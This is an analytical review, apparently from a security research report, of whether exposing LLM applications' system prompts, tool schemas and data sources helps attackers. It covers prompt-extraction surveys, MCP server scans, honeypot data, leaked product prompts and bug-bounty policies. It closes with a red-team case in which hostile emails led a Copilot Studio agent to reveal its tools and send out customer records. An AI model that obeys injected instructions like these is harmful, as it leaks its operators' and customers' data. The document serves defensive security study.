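*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes an attack in which someone questions a company's internal assistant to obtain a confidential document. Its three stages are reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration. During reconnaissance, the attacker learns how the assistant guards the document and may get the assistant to reveal its instructions or the names of its sources. The paper reports one case in which the attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90 percent accuracy over 20 turns.

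The paper has no test in which the attacker skips reconnaissance, so this result does not show whether reconnaissance helped. The result is also hard to assess. The introduction refers to a section with a thorough evaluation, but the paper has no such section, and the graph of information leaking over successive questions is only illustrative. The introduction states that the team's detector caught 96 percent of attacks with a 5 percent false alarm rate, but the results show 75 percent at the same false alarm rate.

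The paper measures a secret in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. If the secret contains *H* bits and each answer reveals at most *b* bits on average, the attacker needs at least *H*/*b* questions. A random nine-digit code contains about 30 bits, so an attacker who learns one bit per question needs about 30 questions.

Balashov and colleagues include learning the code's format in the reconnaissance stage. An attacker who considered eight lengths equally likely would need three more yes/no questions to find the right one, so someone who already knew the length would need 30 questions instead of 33. In this calculation, reconnaissance saves a little time but isn't required for the attack. However, the calculation assumes that the assistant answers every question, so it cannot show how much reconnaissance would help an attacker avoid a refusal.

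### A controlled comparison

To measure the value of disclosure for the airline, experimenters could build a test copy of its agent with invented bookings and ask attackers to obtain improper refunds. They would assign the attackers at random to four groups:

- One group receives no configuration.
- One receives the configuration of an unrelated company's agent.
- One receives the airline's real configuration.
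- One receives a version of the airline's configuration with false details.

Every group would have the same time, tools and number of attempts, and could write whatever attack it thought best. An attacker who didn't know the refund limit could avoid mentioning a figure, as the AgentDojo attackers could leave out a name. The unrelated configuration would serve the same purpose as the generic conversation in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. If it helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from seeing what a configuration looks like rather than from facts about the airline.

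The experimenters would need to run two versions of the comparison, to measure the value of knowing the configuration separately from the value of keeping it secret. In the first version, attackers could not question the agent before attacking, so the gap between the groups would show how much knowing the configuration helps. In the second, attackers could use some of their attempts to ask questions, which would show whether the group without the configuration soon discovered the refund limit and caught up.

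Further groups could each receive only one part of the configuration: the system prompt, the tool schemas, the list of retrieval sources or the guardrail settings. The experimenters should also test one agent whose refund limit is set in code and another whose limit is only in the prompt. They should record the number of attempts before each success and whether the operator noticed the attack.

The experiment would need to be large if the effect is small. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need the following number of independent trials:

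| Success without the configuration | Success with the configuration | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | About 130 |
| 73% | 82% | About 330 |
| 10% | 12% | About 3,800 |

Repeated attempts on one agent are not fully independent, because they all depend on the same prompt and model. The experimenters would therefore need to test many applications, including some that attackers can reach only by email. To measure whether disclosure leads attackers to the weakest target, the experimenters could also let them choose among several applications after reading some or all of the configurations.

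## Surveys of deployed applications and records of attackers' behaviour

Most of the experiments so far took place in controlled test conditions. Researchers have also surveyed deployed applications to find out how many disclose their configuration, and security companies have set up decoy systems, called honeypots, to record what strangers do when they find one. Surveys measure exposure, meaning what an outsider could learn, and honeypots measure attempted attacks. Neither can show by itself that a disclosure caused harm, because that depends on what the attacker would have achieved without the disclosure.

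### Custom GPTs and similar platforms

Since November 2023, OpenAI has let customers build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and connections to outside services. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 made by OpenAI and 200 from an online directory. They obtained the system prompt from 210 of the 216 (97 percent) within three attempts on each. They also obtained uploaded files from all 24 custom GPTs on which they tried this.

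Yu and colleagues could obtain some of the configuration without questioning the model. OpenAI's programming interface returned the names of uploaded files and the schemas of connected tools, which the ordinary web page did not display. The team used the file names to write its requests for the files, but it reports no attempts without the names, so it is unclear how much they helped. After the team reported the problem, OpenAI stopped the interface from returning this information.

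Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, repeated the test on 10,000 custom GPTs from different categories and levels of use. They report that 98.8 percent disclosed their instructions. Many builders had told the model to keep its instructions confidential, but 77.5 percent of the custom GPTs with such defences still disclosed them in response to basic requests. Longer defences that included examples of requests to refuse worked better.

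Wei and colleagues also looked for signs of copying and found 119 pairs of custom GPTs with very similar instructions, including two pairs in which different builders used identical text. One builder may have extracted and reused a competitor's prompt, or both may have started from the same public template.

The broadest survey, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), covers 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers sampled by popularity, function and category, and sent every request ten times. When they could reach a developer, they asked whether the extracted text was genuine. Otherwise, they accepted the text only if it was consistent in at least seven of the ten replies and two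 reviewers agreed.

By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89 percent) leaked their prompts. The rate ranged from 81 percent on one platform to 93.5 percent on another. As in the laboratory, consistent replies may still omit parts of the prompt, and the survey does not report how much of each prompt the team recovered.

The survey does report what the leaked prompts contained. The numbers of applications below come from applying its percentages to the 1,064 that leaked:

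| Content of the leaked prompt | Share | Approximate number of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Text from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Credentials, private service addresses or system identifiers | 1.6% | 17 |
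| Internal rules against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 0.8% | 9 |

Few of these prompts contained a credential, although a popular travel planner's prompt included the key to its mapping service. From the great majority, an attacker would have learned how the application worked but would still have needed to find a use for that knowledge. Yang and colleagues argue that knowing the internal rules would help attackers design ways around them, but they did not test this.

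About 52 percent of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt confidential. This does not show how well such instructions work, because the survey gives no equivalent figure for the 136 applications that did not leak.

The team informed 368 developers directly. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could obtain the prompt. Some removed personal information or cancelled exposed credentials, including the travel planner's key, but the paper does not give a number. These changes reduce the harm of a leak without preventing one, which is the approach OWASP recommends. All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability and paid rewards, while the other four gave no rating. When the paper appeared, the team had not yet heard what the platforms would change.

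### Chatbots on company websites

People without programming skills can publish a custom GPT, so these results may not apply to a chatbot that a company buys from a specialist supplier. Akamai, whose employee Meiri argued for detecting early probing, surveyed chatbots of this kind on more than 170 websites. It asked single, plain questions about what each chatbot could do, what it would refuse, and which documents and tools it could use. It did not try to extract system prompts.

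Akamai counts any answer to its question as a success, even if the answer was no. When asked whether they could act through tools, 45 percent of chatbots answered, but only 24 percent of those, or about 11 percent of all chatbots asked, said they could. When asked whether the platform could automatically take in material from systems such as support tickets, 56 percent answered, and 37 percent of those, or about 21 percent overall, said yes. A larger share, 54 percent, confirmed that they could search a knowledge base or similar material.

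The answers about support tickets may be the most useful to an attacker. In NVIDIA's example, the attack depended on learning that the application read a forum where outsiders could post, and an attacker could use a support ticket in the same way. But Akamai did not know the configuration of most of these chatbots, so some of the answers may have been wrong, and it did not attempt the later attack. It also has a commercial interest in detecting such questions, which gives it a reason to present ordinary answers as a danger.

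### Tool servers that disclose by design

Much of the information about MCP servers is public because developers want people to use their tools. Users can find servers through public catalogues called registries. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries link to code stored elsewhere, and 99 percent of their 52,539 servers linked to public GitHub repositories.

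An outsider can often read tool schemas in public source code. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the main public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry does not hold tool definitions, but Kraishan recovered 69,027 of them from public source code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) covers 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. A company that builds its agent from public tools therefore cannot keep their schemas secret, though it can hide which tools it uses.

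The same listings also contained mistakes. In 5,659 configuration examples on one registry, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had published by accident, and five still worked. Another 516 listings pointed to GitHub account names that their owners had abandoned and that anyone could register. In either case, an attacker could replace a trusted server's tool descriptions with hostile ones without knowing any application's hidden configuration.

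### Tool servers open to the internet

Other surveys looked for running MCP servers that strangers could reach. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119 of them by hand. Censys, which sells internet scan data, describes a much larger scan from April 2026 in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested how servers identify callers. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, ran four scans in July 2026 and in one of them recorded whether callers needed a credential to use the tools.

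| Survey | Servers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 | Servers that listed their tools without authentication | 100% |
| Censys | 12,520 | Servers that listed at least one tool to the scanner | 91% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Servers that exposed tools with no authentication | 41% |
| Padilla | 464 | Servers that let callers use tools without a credential | 23% |

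The first two surveys measured disclosure, because they counted servers that listed their tools to unauthenticated callers. The other two come closer to measuring access, because a caller who needs no credential can also run the tools. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the lower figures in the second pair are consistent with many servers listing their tools to anyone while letting only authorised callers run them. The MCP specification allows this, so a server that discloses its configuration this way is working as intended.

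Headlines about these surveys can blur this distinction. Padilla reports that 91.8 percent of the servers he tested in depth lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access to accounts, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed password or key.

A server may lack authentication on purpose. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. In one clear mistake, a company had connected its customer database to a server meant for internal use and left out authentication, so anyone who found the server could query more than 5,000 records containing names, telephone numbers and addresses.

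A stranger could have learned from the tool list exactly how to query that database. But hiding the list would have left the records open to anyone who guessed the tool's name, whereas requiring a credential would have protected both the list and the records. The harm came from missing access control, which the disclosure made easier to exploit.

Attackers can sometimes guess a server's tool names. In the Censys scan, 43 percent of the servers had exactly the same set of tool names as at least one other server, so someone who had seen one set would know the other. About 90 servers advertised a tool for running commands under one of five similar names.

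These counts also go out of date quickly. Censys had found more than 21,000 servers by 6 May, eight days after the count in the table. In Padilla's scans, 42 percent of the servers that responded on 21 July did not respond three days later. Some of the servers are not real targets. Censys found one that appeared to offer a company's production database settings and concluded that it was probably a honeypot.

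### What strangers ask for

Security companies run most of the honeypots that imitate AI systems, and they sell protection against the attacks they record. Their attack counts usually include automated scans and sometimes other researchers' activity, so a high count may reflect few attackers or none.

In late 2025, GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, set up three kinds of MCP honeypot. One was open, one required a key, and one used a key that the company had deliberately exposed. Strangers found every server within days, but none sent an attack specific to MCP. The commentary *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (mbgsec, 2025) points out that GreyNoise did not test a server whose code was public on GitHub. Such a test might have shown whether attackers study a published configuration before they connect.

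Attackers' interest grew over the winter. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, including a reconnaissance campaign against MCP servers. According to Techzine, this campaign made up 60 percent of the attack traffic by the end of January and came from a different group from the one reselling access to other people's models. The report describes the campaign as preparation for attacks on internal systems, but this is a judgement about the group's purpose, not a record of such attacks.

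GreyNoise counted 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. SecurityWeek reports that 80,469 of the sessions came from one 11-day campaign, which looked for misconfigured servers that would give access to commercial models. GreyNoise thought that security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind an earlier campaign.

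Zenity Labs, part of the company that worked with MITRE on its entries about agents, gives the most detailed account of what strangers wanted to know. Between February and June 2026, its honeypots recorded:

- about 60,000 requests, from 235 internet addresses, that checked whether a server was running or which version of the software it used
- about 31,000 requests, from about 1,000 addresses, for the list of models on a server
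- 446 questions, from 57 addresses, that asked a model to identify itself.

Two addresses sent about 44,000 simple greetings, which seem to make up most of the first category. Zenity Labs also saw attempts to obtain system prompts and find out about tools, but does not count them separately. The data therefore show that reconnaissance of AI systems is common, but not how often it targets the configuration of an LLM application.

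The choice of decoys also affects the result. Ollama and LiteLLM, two of the four programs that Zenity Labs imitated, serve models or pass requests to them. Someone who finds such a server probably wants free use of the model, and the server may have no developer's system prompt to steal. A decoy of the airline's agent, with a refund tool and an internal handbook, would give attackers a reason to ask different questions. The published honeypot data include no customer service agent of this kind.

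Ordinary web servers receive similar probes. In 14 days of logs from one web host, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, found automated searches for AI assistants' credentials alongside searches for cloud passwords. It also found requests to list a server's models. Attackers who search for credentials are trying to steal access directly, so these searches are not evidence that they value knowing how an application is designed.

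### From a first probe to a later step

A few records follow the same source beyond its first contact. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes eight addresses that sent nearly 600 requests to decoy LiteLLM servers over six weeks. The requests progressed from probes to attempts to run commands on the server. But these attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM that had become public just before the campaign. They needed to find servers running the faulty software, but did not need to know any application's prompt, tools or documents.

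The closest link between probing and exploitation comes from an MCP honeypot that ran from May to July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a copy of an entry in a shared threat-intelligence feed, gives these numbers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Sources that reached the server | About 1,000 |
| Sources that communicated using MCP | 596 |
| Sources that went on to exploit the server | 24 |
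| Stolen credentials later used on a live Amazon cloud account | 3 |

The 24 sources ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched a store of secrets 248 times. In two of the three cases involving stolen credentials, the attacker used the account to run AI models. These records show an attack from first contact to misuse of an outside account, in contrast to the quiet that GreyNoise observed in late 2025.

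Disclosure probably played some part, since a caller needs a tool's name and parameters to use it. But the server let anyone run its tools, and the entry does not report whether the 24 attackers read the list of tools first, or how well attackers did when they could not read it. The credentials they stole were also secrets that gave access by themselves. Only 4 percent of the sources that communicated using MCP went on to exploit the server, so counting every probe as the first stage of an attack would greatly exaggerate the threat.

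The NadMesh botnet, a network of hijacked computers, may show attackers using common tool names on a larger scale. Forkast reports that the top exploit in the botnet's July 2026 chart was a call to a command-running tool. Censys had earlier found a tool with the same name on 39 servers. The botnet's operator could have learned the name from public tool lists or guessed it, since it is an obvious name to try. An automated attack can send the same call to every server it finds and see which ones respond, without reading each server's tool list.

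Attackers may also try prompt injection without knowing much about the target. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that a 90-day honeypot study by the cloud security company Wiz recorded "blind prompt injection" among other activity. In computer security, a blind attack is usually one in which the attacker cannot see the target's response, and so has little opportunity to learn the configuration by asking questions. The article gives no success rate, so it does not show whether the lack of information made these attempts less successful.

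No published source connects attempts to learn prompts, tools or data sources with later exploitation across many real applications. Such a connection would be hard to observe. An operator may see both the probing and the attack but not be able to link them, because the attacker can change accounts or internet addresses. If the attacker reads the configuration in a public repository, the operator sees no reconnaissance.

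Honeypots could provide a better test. Researchers could run many pairs of decoy agents with the same weakness, publish the configuration of one agent in each pair and hide the other's, then compare how many attackers exploited each and how many attempts they needed. They would have to advertise both agents equally, since publishing a configuration could also draw attention to the agent. The results would mainly describe automated attacks and attackers looking for easy targets, because someone who wants to attack a particular company has no reason to attack a decoy.

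## Leaked product prompts and how developers responded

Honeypots record strangers probing whatever system they happen to find. Famous products attract people who want one particular text, and since 2023 they have obtained the prompts of several, sometimes with tools and documents as well. Five disclosures show the main routes:

| Product | Date | Route | Best evidence that the material was genuine |
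|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | February 2023 | Chat with the product | Microsoft confirmed it |
| Apple Intelligence | August 2024 | Files in a test version of macOS | The files came with Apple's own software |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Probably chat | Its opening matched the prompt Anthropic published |
| Claude Code | March 2026 | A file left in the released package | Anthropic confirmed the leak |
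| McKinsey's Lilli | February 2026 | Access to the database behind the product | McKinsey confirmed the flaw, but not what it exposed |

### Bing Chat and Claude 4

Kevin Liu, a student, obtained the instructions for Microsoft's new Bing Chat by talking to it. The instructions gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney and prohibited it from revealing that name. Willison (2023) quoted several of the rules on 9 February. One restricted jokes, poems and other creative writing involving influential politicians, activists and heads of state. Another, which did not stop Liu, required the chatbot to refuse requests for its rules because they were confidential.

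The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) warned that the model might have invented the prompt or repeated an outdated version. Liu noted that the model gave similar wording each time, but models can also repeat invented text consistently. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge on 14 February that the prompt was genuine.

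No known attack relied on this text. An outsider could also have found some of it by using the product, since anyone who asked for a poem about a head of state would have run into that rule.

In May 2025, Anthropic published most of the system prompt for its Claude 4 chat models. The Decoder reported that an X user known as Pliny the Liberator put a fuller version, of more than 60,000 characters, on GitHub that month. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, found that the GitHub version started with the published material and continued with instructions for the tools, including 6,471 tokens on web search alone. The matching start makes the rest more credible but doesn't prove it is authentic. Readers learned when the model searches, how it decides how many searches to run, and how much of a source it may quote. These facts are useful to a customer, and no known attack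 has used them.

### Apple Intelligence and Claude Code

A Reddit user found Apple's prompts in a system folder on a computer running the first beta of macOS 15.1, without questioning a model. Willison's *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (2024) reproduced one for rewriting email replies. According to Android Authority's *Hidden prompts reveal Apple Intelligence's not-so-secret recipe* (2024), the prompts also told the model not to hallucinate (make things up). heise online reported that some experts doubted whether a model could reliably follow such an instruction.

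Willison had assumed that Apple trained a separate add-on to the model for tasks such as summarising, but he learned from the files that it also used prompts. Such details interest competitors and programmers more than attackers. Apple is not known to have responded, and it could hardly have hidden the text from people who had the files on their computers.

The Claude Code leak was much larger. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent on npm, a registry that programmers use to share software. The package included a source map, a file that lets programmers turn a compressed program back into readable code. Within hours, a researcher had found it and posted a link. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports a total of 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. *Inside Claude Code* counts more than 40 tools in the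 code. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who thought the system prompts were especially valuable.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak to Fortune, attributed it to human error in packaging, and said it exposed no customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the package, but programmers had already made more than 40,000 copies. Anthropic then sent over 8,000 copyright takedown requests, according to a status page by pete-builds (2026). These requests could limit copying by competitors, but attackers who had already read the code could still use what they had learned.

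The leak revealed less about the system prompts than its size suggests. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, and Zheng and colleagues had already compared one of its extracted prompts with a copy that others had taken from an earlier package. Nolan reports that an early version had exposed its original code in February 2025. The new material was mainly the rest of the program, such as the code that enforces permissions.

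Security experts made somewhat different predictions about how much the leak would help attackers. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Fortune that knowledge of the internal processes could help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards. Melissa Bischoping of Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leak was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation", although it gave real insight into how the tool resists abuse.

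Two later events came close to testing these predictions. Within days, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical flaw in Claude Code's permission system, which a later release appears to have fixed. SecurityWeek's account quotes a programmer's comment from the source code, so Adversa probably had the leaked files or an equivalent copy. If so, disclosure helped someone find a weakness. But the weakness was in program code, not in a prompt or a tool description, and the people who reported it were trying to get it fixed. Notebookcheck also reports that the leaked code already contained a correction that the public versions did not use. In Swire's terms, this information helps defenders as well as attackers.

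Criminals also used the leak to spread malware. The same status page describes a campaign that targeted people looking for the leaked code. The criminals needed to know only that many people wanted it.

### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an internal assistant the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security company's automated agent gained access to the production database without a password on 28 February 2026. According to CodeWall, the agent could read 95 prompt and model configurations, including Lilli's guardrails, and 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches. It could also reach 46.5 million chat messages.

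CodeWall informed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the routes that required no login, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the technical documentation. Closing the routes would have stopped this attack even if the documentation had stayed public. Blocking the documentation could slow down anyone looking for another flaw.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the flaw but said an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. McKinsey and CodeWall could both be right, because CodeWall's figures count what its agent could have read, and CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm each flaw. CodeWall's post describes the prompts without reproducing any, and BeyondMachines repeats the figures only as what the flaw reportedly exposed. CodeWall also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits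 from a dramatic account.

This was the most complete of the five disclosures, covering prompts, guardrails and retrieval sources, but it came after the break-in and did not make the break-in possible. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, described the causes as "classic AppSec failures", or ordinary application security mistakes. He and CodeWall were more worried that the agent could also have changed the prompts, which could have altered the advice that thousands of consultants received. Reading a prompt first might help an attacker make a change that nobody notices, but protecting the prompt from changes matters more than hiding it. No one is known to have used Lilli's configuration in a later attack.

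### Collections of leaked prompts

Volunteers gather leaked prompts in public collections, many of them on GitHub. Pliny maintains one. Documentation on Mintlify describes a large collection with folders for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each folder holds current prompts, older versions and, where available, the unedited text.

Researchers, including Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues, rely on these collections because companies rarely supply the prompts of real products for testing. Others read the prompts to understand the products, as Willison does when he treats leaked tool instructions as a missing manual. Breunig (2025) compared the prompts of two Claude versions to see which behaviors Anthropic had corrected, and concluded that the system prompt defines most of a chatbot's user experience.

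A copy of a system prompt can be accurate when someone adds it to a collection and out of date soon afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the new prompt had a much longer section on child safety and a new one on disordered eating, and that other instructions were gone. Anyone planning around the February text in late April would have relied on rules that no longer applied.

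Other entries may never have been accurate. *leaked-system-prompts' Grok 3 System Prompt (2025)* cites only a shared conversation with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The text is introduced as a set of prompts and guidelines "as of April 23, 2025" and summarises them under headings. It reads more like Grok's description of itself than a developer's instructions.

A model that can search the web may find a system prompt in a collection or official publication and repeat it, and users may mistake it for the model's own. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, refused to show its system prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then considered a display fault. When another user obtained what looked like the prompt, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt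 through a search and repeated it. He could not tell whether it had, because the product did not show the model's intermediate steps.

These errors can also skew experiments. If researchers use an extracted prompt from a collection as the correct answer, a new extraction method may score well by repeating its mistakes. Prompts published by developers avoid this problem only if they match the text the product uses.

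### Prompts that developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI developers in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. The institute also notes that a European Union code of practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. A prompt given to a regulator does not necessarily become public.

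Anthropic has published some of its prompts since August 2024. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models it posts one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not post the versions used when search is turned on. The published text also omits the tool descriptions, which Willison considers arguably more important for people who want to use Claude well. In April 2026 he asked Claude for them directly, and it listed 23 tools, so Anthropic apparently does not stop the product from giving them to a customer.

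xAI published its prompts in response to an embarrassing incident. On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

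Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, had already explained that the company chose not to protect its prompts because users should be able to see its instructions to Grok. His argument was about accountability, not security. The person who changed the prompt in May had access to it, so hiding it from outsiders would not have prevented the incident.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison (2025) could not find that text in the history of the published prompts and concluded that xAI's manual updates were inadequate. At least in this case, people who relied on the published prompts did not see the instruction. The published prompts were still useful afterwards because xAI posted its corrections there. Willison could follow individual changes, including one that told Grok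 not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish prompts for its chat products, but in September xAI still had a public collection of prompts for Grok and its bot on X. xAI also publishes the code of its coding agent. OpenAI does something similar for Codex, and Willison (2026) links to the base instructions that Codex uses with GPT-5.5. OpenAI publishes instructions for its coding agent but not its main chatbot, while Anthropic does the reverse. This difference would be surprising if publication clearly made either kind of product less secure. The companies may have different commercial reasons, since programmers often expect to inspect a tool that runs on their own computers.

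### Bug-bounty rules and OpenClaw's risk rating

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The rules of each bounty show which discoveries the company considers serious enough to reward.

Microsoft's position has changed since the Bing Chat leak. In its August 2023 rules, the severity of an information leak depended on how confidential the data was, and the system prompt was one example of such data (Microsoft, 2023). Under its current classification, extracting or reconstructing a service's system prompt, through the service or in any other way, "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Microsoft gives the highest severity to prompt injections that steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any click from them.

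Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $12,000 for reports of information disclosure, but attacks that aim only to leak the prompt typically earn nothing. The rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot contain the same exclusion. If the airline adopted this approach, a researcher could earn a bounty for using the $200 refund limit to take money from another passenger's booking, but not for extracting the limit alone.

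Google (2023) took a middle position in its criteria, accepting reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. This distinguishes a leaked password from a leaked instruction about tone, but someone still has to decide whether a refund limit is sensitive. Google opened a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025, so these criteria are better evidence of its view in 2023 than of its current rules.

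OpenAI (2026) started a bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose the company's proprietary information and excludes jailbreaks, but does not mention system prompts. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's unpublished prompt is proprietary, but this would be harder to argue for the Codex instructions, which OpenAI publishes. The programme accepts prompt injections through third-party text if they hijack a victim's agent at least half the time and cause a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information.

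Anthropic's public bounty policy lists findings that the company excludes from rewards at its own discretion. A copy of Claude's published core prompt has no obvious value as a report, since anyone can download it. Anthropic might treat a leak of its unpublished prompts or a customer's prompt differently.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, makes a similar judgement about tools. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of a threat model organised around MITRE's catalogue, covers an attacker who asks the agent which tools it has. The project has no specific protection against this and rates the remaining risk as low because the tools "are generally documented". It recommends only that developers consider controlling which tools are visible. The project rates the extraction of sensitive data from a session as a medium risk, even though OpenClaw keeps different senders' sessions apart.

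The rating is low because the tools are public, not because there is evidence that knowing them is useless. An attacker who can read about a tool in the documentation gains little by asking the agent for its name. But the documentation does not show which tools a particular owner has turned on or describe private tools that the owner wrote. The same reasoning could lead to a higher rating for the airline's refund tool.

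These rules all reflect the judgement of people who know their products well, and they fit OWASP's advice not to rely on a secret prompt. They are also practical, since a company that paid for every leaked prompt might receive thousands of reports about prompts it could not keep hidden for long. A company could refuse to pay and still believe that a leak helps attackers slightly, or that the money is better spent on fixing the next step of an attack.

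### Publication as a natural test

Companies that publish their prompts provide a natural test of whether secrecy protects a product. If it does, attacks on products with public prompts should succeed more often, other things being equal. No known attack on Claude or Grok has succeeded because the company published its prompt.

The companies choose the text, which is one weakness of this test. A developer who expects the public to read a prompt can leave out anything that would help an attacker and enforce important limits in code. Anthropic omits the tool descriptions, from which an attacker would learn the most about what the agent can do. Even if these companies publish their prompts without harm, that would not show that every other developer could do so safely.

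The prompts of the products used for comparison are not really secret either. The public collections contain prompts from OpenAI and Google, and most of the applications that Yang and colleagues surveyed leaked theirs. Comparing Claude with ChatGPT would therefore mostly mean comparing a product whose prompt is officially published with one whose prompt is available unofficially. Attackers could succeed equally often against both, even if reading prompts helped them a lot.

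Accidental leaks avoid some of the selection because the company did not edit the text before it got out. The Claude Code leak is the most informative of the five in this respect. It exposed far more than Anthropic normally publishes, and its date is clear, so researchers could compare successful attacks on Claude Code before and after 31 March 2026 with those on another coding agent over the same period. They would have to choose the other agent carefully, since several already had public code. They would also need to separate the leak's effect from that of new releases, which changed Claude Code's defences within days.

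Nobody has published such a comparison. No confirmed attack that depended on the leaked prompts came to light in the eight months after the leak, which makes a large and immediate effect less likely. This is much weaker evidence against small effects, because victims rarely know what an attacker read beforehand. It also may not apply to developers with weaker controls, such as an airline that enforced its refund limit only in the prompt.

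## Red-team reports that follow disclosure to its consequences

Security testers have published complete attacks in which they learned part of an agent's configuration and then stole data or made the agent act improperly. These demonstrations show that disclosure can come before harm, but not that the harm depended on it. The attacker might instead have guessed the same facts, found them in public documentation, or given the hijacked model a goal and let it find the right tool.

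### A customer service agent that read every email

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video of a customer service agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without programming. When a client emailed a request, the agent looked up the client's history, chose a consultant and forwarded the request, with no employee involved.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified replica agent that responded to any email sent to its inbox. The agent had a file showing which employee handled each customer account, a tool that fetched customer records from Salesforce, and a tool that sent email. Zenity Labs assumed that the attacker had found the inbox's address. One hostile email made the agent reply with the names of its knowledge sources, and another made it list its tools, including an internal one that Copilot Studio uses to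 search an agent's documents.

A second report, which Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* dates to 7 July 2025, covers data theft. Zenity Labs used the names of the account file and the Salesforce tool, both from the first part. An email that named the file brought back its full contents, about ten rows. Another email told the agent how to use the Salesforce tool and brought back customer records. Nobody at the company had to click on anything. The reply with customer records held dozens of them, as many as would fit in one email, although Zenity Labs describes the result as the theft of the entire customer database.

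Zenity reported the vulnerability to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on 13 March, issued a fix by 24 April, and on 28 April granted an $8,000 bounty, rating the flaw critical. It did not explain the fix. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for hostile prompts, and warned that other wordings could still get through. MITRE includes the demonstration in ATLAS, and PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, divides it into 14 steps.

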